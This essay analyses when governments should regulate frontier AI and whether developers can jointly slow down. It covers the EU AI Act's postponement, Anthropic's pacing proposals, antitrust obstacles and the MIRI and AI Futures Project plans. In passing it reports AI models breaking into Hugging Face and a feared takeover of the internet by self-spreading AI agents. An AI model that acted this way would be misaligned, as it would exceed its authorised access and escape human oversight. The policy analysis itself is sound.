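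A leading AI company may have more time than public scores suggest because its best model is still private, or less time because a rival's best model is private too. Hidden progress by rivals threatens joint pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it could not know exactly how close OpenAI was to Astra.

Companies also choose which delays to announce. If a company quietly holds a model back for a month, or considers a delay and decides against it, outsiders may never find out. An announced delay can be good publicity, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. The suspicion was reasonable, though Epoch AI found that the jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws was real. The three cases cannot show how often developers wait, or how often they decide not to because a rival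 is too close.

Secrecy also makes Anthropic's most demanding promise hard to apply. The promise takes effect only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack enough information to tell. It could lead by many months and still be unable to establish that the promise applied.

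## When to legislate: the arguments and the record

A law can hold a company to a promise to pause that it could otherwise withdraw when a competitor catches up. But legislators deciding when to act face the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily, but they can't tell what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and it is much harder to change. A legislature may therefore write the wrong law if it acts early, or be unable to make the right one work if it waits.

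### Holding legislative power in reserve

In an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart argues for waiting. He thinks the "pacing problem," the widening gap between fast technology and slow law, is often a reason to wait, although people who want early rules often cite it as a reason to act. He regards the power to legislate as a real option that a government can hold "in reserve," so he would judge a new rule by its effect on later flexibility as well as by its immediate benefits.

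Some history supports Rinehart's view. Winter and Bullock, who want governments to do much more than he does, mention the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also discuss SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and a few months later the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out all the earlier research, but it is still far below the bill's threshold. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have needed a new bill to change that threshold.

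Rinehart accepts that waiting has a drawback, because companies that use AI have to plan without knowing what the law will require. He thinks this uncertainty explains why some of them ask for regulation. Meta, for example, supports a federal law on children's apps, and he thinks it does so mainly to reduce its own legal risk. He still prefers the uncertainty to a badly written state law.

### Whether the power to act survives

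The argument for waiting depends on the government still being able to act when the evidence arrives. It will usually have the legal authority, since Congress will have the same power to regulate AI in 2030 as it has today. But the option to regulate can lose much of its value while the government waits.

Part of the problem is the time it takes to make a law. According to Winter and Bullock, only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

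However, slow law-making is not in itself a reason to start sooner, because it reduces the value of starting now and the value of waiting by the same proportion. Suppose a law has the same odds of +100 or −80 as the act in the worked example, and losing the chance to pass it leaves things as they are, so F is 0. The evidence takes two years on average to arrive and the chance to pass the law lasts six years on average, so q is 0.75. Legislators then need three years to write and pass the law, and the probability that the chance lasts that long is e^(−3/6), or about 0.61. Starting now is worth 10 × 0.61, or about 6, while waiting for the evidence is worth 50 × 0.75 × 0.61, or about 23.

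Preparation helps a lot in this example. If officials had expert staff and draft rules ready, and legislators needed one year instead of three, waiting would be worth about 32.

The calculation assumes that the law does not become harder to pass as the industry grows, which is doubtful. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). The companies included the AI developer Mistral, but also ASML, Philips and Siemens, which make chip-making machines, medical equipment and industrial machinery. As AI spreads into ordinary products, a growing number of established companies have a reason to resist rules on it. But these companies were lobbying to delay a law that had already passed, so legislating early does not avoid the problem.

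Governments can also give up the option to legislate later. In 2025 the US Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, or five in its final version. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because Congress passes so few laws that it probably wouldn't have repealed it or replaced the state laws with federal ones. People who want to delay legislation to stay flexible have a reason to agree, even if they dislike the state laws.

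The agencies that hold the power may change too. Rinehart's list of existing safeguards includes an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. A reader commenting on Bullock (2026) said the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove the FTC's members at will. The reader thought this would make it very difficult for the agency to build the expert staff that later regulation would require.

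### Preparing without deciding

Winter and Bullock published their answer, *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty*, in April 2026 through the Institute for Law & AI, where Winter is director and Bullock is a senior research fellow. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The essay assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. It also assumes that a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight. The last assumption separates Winter and Bullock from Rinehart.

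They would therefore leave most substantive rules for later and start at once on the measures in the table.

| Measure | What it would involve | Costs and risks that Winter and Bullock mention |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and reporting | Companies publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to a government office, with audits later | Possible exposure of trade secrets; audits are a somewhat heavier burden |
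| Whistleblower protection | Staff may report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law | Some frivolous lawsuits; leaks of trade secrets if the protection is too broad |
| Information sharing | Secure channels between agencies, allied governments and companies | Little burden on companies |
| Flexible definitions | Agencies, not legislatures, decide which models count as frontier models and update the definition | Less democratic control; less certainty for startups |
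| Testing | A permanent legal basis and more money for the US government's AI testing center | Public money |
| Security | Voluntary standards against theft of models, which companies must meet to get federal grants and contracts | Little burden on companies |
| Hiring | Better pay, faster recruitment and a reserve of private experts for emergencies | Public money; private pay can be many times higher |
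| Restraint on overriding state laws | Congress waits until it has decided on a federal rule | Companies may face differing state laws |

Most of this is cheap compared with what companies spend on AI. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding its American counterpart receives, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would still be worth paying for. Such reasoning could justify almost any expense. It is least convincing for political effort, which they also want governments to use almost without limit, because a legislature that devotes a whole session to reporting rules may have no time left for anything else.

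Critics may also fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reports and expert staff are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Because of the risk of abuse, they leave broader emergency powers off their list. They note that the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic, a domestic company, in a contract dispute. In a real emergency, however, people might want the government to have those powers.

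The strategy is weaker on when to stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock expect a substantive response once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but people will disagree about when that is. Conditional rules, one of the tools they mention, could help. A legislature can pass a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a certain test of hacking ability. Legislators would have to agree on the trigger before they knew which companies it would affect. But Winter and Bullock do not propose a particular trigger, and without one a government could keep preparing for as long as it liked.

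### How Anthropic came to want binding rules

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, gives an unusually full account of someone waiting and then deciding to act. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But the company did not know what form the risks would take, or how to test for them and reduce them. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers.

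He had seen this happen on a small scale with Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, he says, it is likely to spend 95% of its effort on ones that turn out to matter little, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list at all. A law is harder to rewrite than a company's policy. This was partly why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

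Anthropic therefore supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. California and New York adopted such laws in 2025, and Anthropic backed another in Illinois in early 2026. Amodei says the aim was to gather evidence for more precise laws later, much as Winter and Bullock recommend.

He now thinks the evidence has arrived, and his main example is Claude Mythos Preview. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain level of training computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He also wants security standards to protect models from theft, and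 safeguards against political favoritism in the government's decisions.

Waiting provided good evidence about hacking, the first of the four dangers, in the form of Mythos. Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. For those risks, his proposal is still partly a precaution of the kind he thought premature in 2024, though it is milder than a fixed list of safety measures because testing would itself provide information. He would also hold off on tougher rules, like those for nuclear materials, until there is evidence that AI needs them.

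The lesson came from Anthropic building a more capable model, testing it and announcing the results. Amodei mentions nothing that anyone discovered through the disclosure laws. A legislature that relies on learning this way has to wait for developers to create the danger first.

Both the evidence and the politics changed. Amodei says it was hard in earlier years to persuade policymakers to do anything, and that measures like transparency "have felt like all that was possible." If so, binding rules were hardly an option then, and Anthropic was not really choosing to delay them. He now sees a "window of opportunity" created by visible risks, early signs of AI's economic effects and a public backlash against leaving the industry unregulated.

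The threshold in his plan may become outdated. Winter and Bullock warn that thresholds based only on training computation soon do, because smaller models keep improving and computation keeps getting cheaper. If Congress wrote a fixed number into the law, it could repeat the mistake in SB 1047. Letting an agency update the number would help.

### Whether binding rules protect incumbents

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first charge has some force. Anthropic already has safety teams and experience with outside testing, so new requirements would cost it less than they would a company trying to catch up. An agency with the power to block releases could also delay a challenger's first major product while the incumbents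 kept selling theirs.

A computation threshold would spare most startups, but not one about to become a serious competitor. Rinehart's explanation of Meta's lobbying suggests a less sinister motive, that a company may just want one predictable rule instead of many uncertain ones. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the effect on competition would depend largely on details such as who pays for the tests, how long they take and whether a company can appeal.

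The charge also matters for when to legislate. If incumbents gain influence as they grow, waiting may produce rules that suit them better. But early on, when few officials understand the technology, the companies that know most about frontier models are the best placed to shape a law. Expert staff who do not depend on the companies for information would help in either case.

### Europe legislates early, then postpones

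The European Union chose to act early. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with rules that depended on how risky each use of AI was. During negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with its provisions due to apply in stages. The first draft missed an important development, but the slow process gave legislators a chance to correct the omission before the law was final.

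The rules for high-risk systems caused more trouble. These cover AI used in sensitive areas such as schools, law enforcement and the management of workers, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Developers have to manage risks, keep documentation and make human oversight possible, among other duties. They can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, but those bodies fell behind schedule.

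In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It moved the start date for these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not postpone the chapter on general-purpose models, so the case is better evidence about AI in hiring or policing than about frontier AI.

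Officially, the rules were postponed because standards, guidance and the national enforcement authorities were late. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping to the original date risked a significant increase in costs. A minister from Cyprus, which then held the Council's presidency, also called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the Council's final vote.

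Critics saw other motives. Mukherjee and Meijer reported for Reuters in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) that the proposal followed pushback from big technology companies. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that lawmakers had reopened the Act without a proper impact assessment and before some of its main safeguards applied. It warned that powerful companies could now treat the period between a law's adoption and its application as a second chance to weaken it. The consumer organization BEUC argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that reopening the law would also undermine the work of responsible businesses that had already prepared for it.

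The official and critical accounts can both be true, because the standards were late and companies that wanted a delay could use that as an argument. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EDPB (the board of Europe's data protection authorities) and the EU's data protection supervisor supported simpler procedures but were concerned about the postponement. They asked lawmakers to keep the original date for some duties, such as transparency, and to keep other delays as short as possible.

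### Information or only time

Whether the delay has option value depends on what the EU learns from it. The delay does give the standards bodies time to finish their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025, including a small group of experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. At a meeting in November 2025, the Commission was still pressing for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue standards."

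A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a standard on quality management for the AI Act as published, and those on risk management and trustworthiness as still under development. The drafting process has also drawn complaints about secrecy. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

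Standards help companies comply, but to judge whether the duties protect people or cost too much, legislators also need evidence about the systems in use and the harm they cause. The EU has delayed two tools that could provide it. Companies must enter high-risk systems in a central EU database before using them, but Henning (2026) reported in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission would not set it up until the second half of 2027. The Omnibus also gave national authorities until August 2027 to open regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out AI systems under official supervision.

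The delay therefore seems to have given the EU mostly extra time, along with some technical guidance. Raposo (2026) reaches a similar verdict in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, although she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real." If she is right, the EU has postponed excessive requirements without fixing them. If EDRi is right that the rules were needed, people have gone without protection while the EU learned little.

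The EU would also have learned something from enforcing the rules in August 2026. Companies would have tried to comply, regulators would have seen which duties were unworkable, and the database might have filled up. But many companies would have spent money guessing what the law required, then more when the standards came out. A partial start, like the one the data protection authorities suggested, might have provided some of the information at a lower cost.

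The Commission originally proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, according to a European Commission document on the proposal. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But a fixed date does not ensure that the standards will be ready, and if they are late again in 2027, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

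Some effects of the postponement will also outlast it. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The extra 16 months allow more systems to qualify, and part of the EU's option to regulate them expires with each one that does. Developers update much of their software often, which may limit the effect, but companies now have a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes.

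### When an incident reopens a window

The Omnibus also adds a ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools made for the purpose and general tools that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies from December 2026. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, legislators added the ban after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

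An incident can give legislators a new chance to act, even during an effort to reduce regulation. It helped that the harm was easy to understand, the victims were identifiable and legislators were already negotiating a suitable bill. The scandal did much less to strengthen the rest of the Act. The same vote that banned the images postponed the high-risk duties, and EDRi complained that other abuses, such as emotion recognition used against migrants, remained legal.

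The American examples are less clear-cut. California adopted a transparency law the year after SB 1047 was vetoed, so some kind of state law was still possible, although the new one required less of developers. When Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026, nothing had replaced the federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed. If Amodei is right, Mythos has since led Washington to consider federal rules again, and much stronger ones than the rule the government abandoned.

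All these windows depended on political attention, which can return. Other windows close permanently, for example after people have copied a dangerous model or if nobody survives an accident. Someone who expects the first serious AI accident to be limited and visible can reasonably plan to legislate after it, but that plan is much riskier if the first accident could be a catastrophe. Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and the harm may be much greater.

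Even after a survivable incident, attention may fade before legislators have written a law. The ban on sexual images passed quickly partly because legislators could add it to a bill already in progress. A law on testing frontier models would need definitions, testing methods and people able to judge the results. Officials could prepare all of these before they knew what the incident would be.

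## Attempts to make a joint slowdown possible

Rivals can wait together only if each can tell whether the others are waiting too. AI developers mostly cannot tell, especially when a rival is in another country, so a joint slowdown is not yet possible. Someone would first have to define what counts as slowing down, find ways to check it and decide who settles disputes. During 2026, several leading developers and many of their employees asked governments to help make a joint slowdown possible.

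An option can expire before people have finished building it. Suppose the means of checking take an average of three years to develop, and AI systems that would be too dangerous without them take an average of two years to arrive. If both arrive at constant rates, the chance that the means are ready in time is 40%. If developers slowed down enough to extend the two years to three, the chance would rise to 50%. A modest slowdown can therefore improve the chance that a larger one will be possible later.

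In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

### From an option to pause to a call to slow down

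In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on June 4, 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how AI systems might come to design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. They wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable systems, and they expected Anthropic to slow or pause if the other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner."

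Favaro and Clark acknowledged that much of what a joint slowdown would need was missing. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. That proof would be hard to get because training runs are easy to hide, since the chips and electricity they use have many other purposes. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Governments have built verification systems for other technologies, but Favaro and Clark note that this took decades.

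A company gives up nothing by promising to stop if everyone else verifiably stops, as long as no one can verify that they have. The promise may still be useful, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm is more willing to stop if it thinks its rival is probably reasonable, and a public promise is some evidence that the company making it is.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to back international work on technical tools and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but did want to be able to slow down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,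 OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter's limited request let people sign even if they disagreed about whether the danger was close. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the limited request was the main reason the letter attracted so many senior people, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it. By one count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously absent.

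Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the wording was too soft. The signers wanted time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but Soares doubts that either could restrain machines that had begun to improve themselves in earnest. If he is right, the option to slow down is useful only before that point, and tools finished even a little later would be almost useless.

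State lawmakers asked for more in a September 4 letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), urging the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. The lawmakers, who were behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety, described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the July statement: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei's reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet by infecting computers on a vast scale.

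Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out long plans. Studying them, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are capable enough that researchers can learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

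His plan had three steps.

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
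3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Evaluators inside a company could solve part of the verification problem because they would see unannounced progress. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But an evaluator at Anthropic learns nothing about a laboratory in China, so the first step helps mainly with the second step.

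### Support, suspicion and a lawsuit

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right," as Berkowitz reported. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the proposal within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, disagreed, and Washington then dismissed the idea as a hoax.

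In the two months before the July statement, the Trump administration had already restricted several frontier models under mostly unpublished rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials could evidently hold back products, but holding back training inside a company is harder because the company can train a model without releasing or exporting it.

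Chinese observers had reasons to be wary of Anthropic's June call for a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping advanced chips from it. A Chinese official could easily read that as containment, since China would accept limits on its speed while the United States kept the better hardware. The two governments have started smaller, with a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

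American antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause closely resembles such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. They may not be able to defend it on safety grounds. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Act.

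The risk depends on the design. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | The developers, under conditions they set together | High |
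| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | Lower, but one firm's failure still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | The law | Largely disappears |

Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause trustworthy also make it easier to attack in court. A written commitment, notices between companies, inspections and penalties for cheating are evidence that competitors made an agreement. Even a company that expected to win might not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the same fear inside the laboratories. It also quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. If the two leading companies combined their efforts, the arrangement would be an obvious target for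 antitrust lawyers, even if it improved safety.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Public agreement is weak evidence of a secret bargain, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from publicly supporting a slowdown.

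Felstead does not want to exempt AI companies from antitrust law in general, because a safety agreement could be used to hide ordinary collusion. Official guidance could explain which kinds of cooperation are acceptable. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring with each other.

### The White House Accord and Anthropic's delay

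By the end of September, Washington had moved partway towards the proposal it had dismissed. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported that the White House announced the first deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

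Auditors who work at all the leading American companies could eventually verify a joint slowdown. But none of these steps limits how fast a company may improve its models, and a company could meet both deadlines without delaying anything.

On November 30 Anthropic postponed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) of its next model from November to January at the earliest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law and announced the delay among the steps Anthropic would take without waiting for one. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wanted the time to deal with safety and security concerns. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work and that Amodei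 called a six-week delay "very substantial."

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research on making future models more capable, although safety researchers may use it. Parekh adds that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei presents all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

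| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for an option to pause | None |
| July 28 | Employees ask for tools to pace the frontier | None |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Altman and Musk agree | None at once; Anthropic starts working with embedded evaluators |
| September 29 | White House Accord | None from the steps announced so far |
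| November 30 | Anthropic announces its own limits | At least six weeks' delay in pretraining, and a 14-day wait after each frontier model |

Of these attempts, only one company's decision to delay its own work clearly changed anyone's pace. OpenAI's pauses in the summer also slowed its work, but they followed a break-in by its own models and did not depend on an agreement either. Besides the one company's delay, the campaign for a joint slowdown has so far produced promises and some of the people who could check whether they are kept.

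A six-week delay is significant in this industry. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would reduce it by about half.

The waiting period is less impressive. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal that a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slow from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. If Anthropic needs six more generations of models once recursive self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks.

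Amodei proposes a law requiring a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. On Häggström's assumption, that would add a year to a year and a half, roughly the time Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The gain would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Still, the difference between 14 days and 90 is a fair measure of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to wait too.

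The law would also require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. No company could train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds without corresponding progress in safety. These rules would solve the antitrust problem by replacing an agreement between competitors with a legal duty, but they would bind only companies under American law.

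Anthropic's statements are in some tension. In June the company said it wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He may mean only that nobody should pause now, but a rival judging whether Anthropic would honor a joint pause would want to know whether he opposes pausing at any time.

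### Two designs for a longer delay

MIRI and the AI Futures Project, two nonprofit research groups, want much more time than any company has proposed. MIRI would stop frontier development, and the AI Futures Project would slow it down.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI propose that countries first build an "off switch," the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI work everywhere. Countries would then use it to halt frontier development until they had good reason to believe it could resume safely. The first stage resembles the July statement's request, but MIRI already expects countries to need the switch.

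A draft treaty that MIRI published later in 2025 describes how a halt might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations, well below the estimated figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Countries would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing models.

The treaty relies on chips because they are the easiest input to AI development to count. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that draw a lot of power. Governments would trace the chips and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to registered, monitored sites. Inspectors would then have to tell whether a site was training a new model or only running an existing one for customers.

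Counting chips becomes less effective as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. MIRI therefore also proposes banning research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine the monitoring. This may be the most burdensome part of the plan, because a ban on research is harder to enforce than a limit on data centers and would require governments to monitor scientists as well as computing hardware.

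The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed among the United States, China and other major powers. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would continue building more capable systems step by step, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

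A limit on the pace of AI development is harder to inspect than a halt. An inspector can see that a data center is idle, but a data center training a permitted model looks much like one training a forbidden model. Openness would help, since outsiders who knew a company's methods and results could notice progress that its declared work did not explain. It would also bring lagging companies closer to the frontier. That would spread power more widely, as the AI Futures Project wants, but any company that broke the agreement would start from a stronger position.

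Of the two plans, a halt does more to preserve the option to build superintelligence safely, but it may also slow learning if researchers need new models to study. A slowdown protects the option less so that researchers can keep learning. The formula for the survival probability, q, makes this tradeoff clearer, though the numbers in the table are only illustrative.

| Policy | Average time to learn enough | Average time until the option expires | q |
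|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 years | 2 years | 0.33 |
| Slowdown | 4 years | 8 years | 0.67 |
| Halt | 8 years | 20 years | 0.71 |
| Halt with little learning | 16 years | 20 years | 0.56 |
| Halt that breaks down sooner | 8 years | 10 years | 0.56 |

The halt is slightly better than the slowdown if it lasts and researchers can still learn a good deal from existing models. Amodei opposes a halt, but he calls those models an "almost endless gold mine of insight," which supports the second condition. The slowdown is better if safety research needs stronger systems or if governments would soon abandon a halt.

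Both plans postpone any benefits of superintelligence, including the medical benefits Bostrom expects, so they are easiest to defend for someone who thinks the risk is high or also considers the interests of future generations.

### If a less careful rival keeps going

The most common objection is that if careful developers slow down, a careless one will take the lead. Favaro and Clark accept that this "could leave everyone less safe." The objection is strongest against unilateral delays, and it is why the July signers asked for verification first. But verification would never be perfect. If a country secretly kept one large project running, the honest participants' pause might help it gain a decisive lead.

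The AI Futures Project replies that a leader's slowdown also slows its followers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a country or internationally. They expect American limits to slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones and could steal better algorithms and models if American companies had them. *AI 2040* puts an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start with domestic regulation.

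Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and work at half speed for a year. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by six months, to two. But if half of Chinese companies' progress depends on copying the American frontier, and that half also slows by 50%, they advance by nine months while the Americans advance by six. The lead then shrinks by only three months, to five.

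Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so they could slow down briefly at home without losing their lead, but they could not wait until 2040. Better security and chip controls might protect the lead for longer. But chip controls also make it harder to persuade China to join an agreement, so a government that uses them to make a domestic slowdown possible may make an international one less likely.

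The objection is weaker if a misaligned superintelligence would be equally harmful whoever built it, because building it first would not protect a country. Both sides would then prefer to stop together, as they do in the models of joint waiting once the risk is high enough. But if American and Chinese leaders disagreed about the risk, they would still disagree about whether to stop.

### Who gains from a limit

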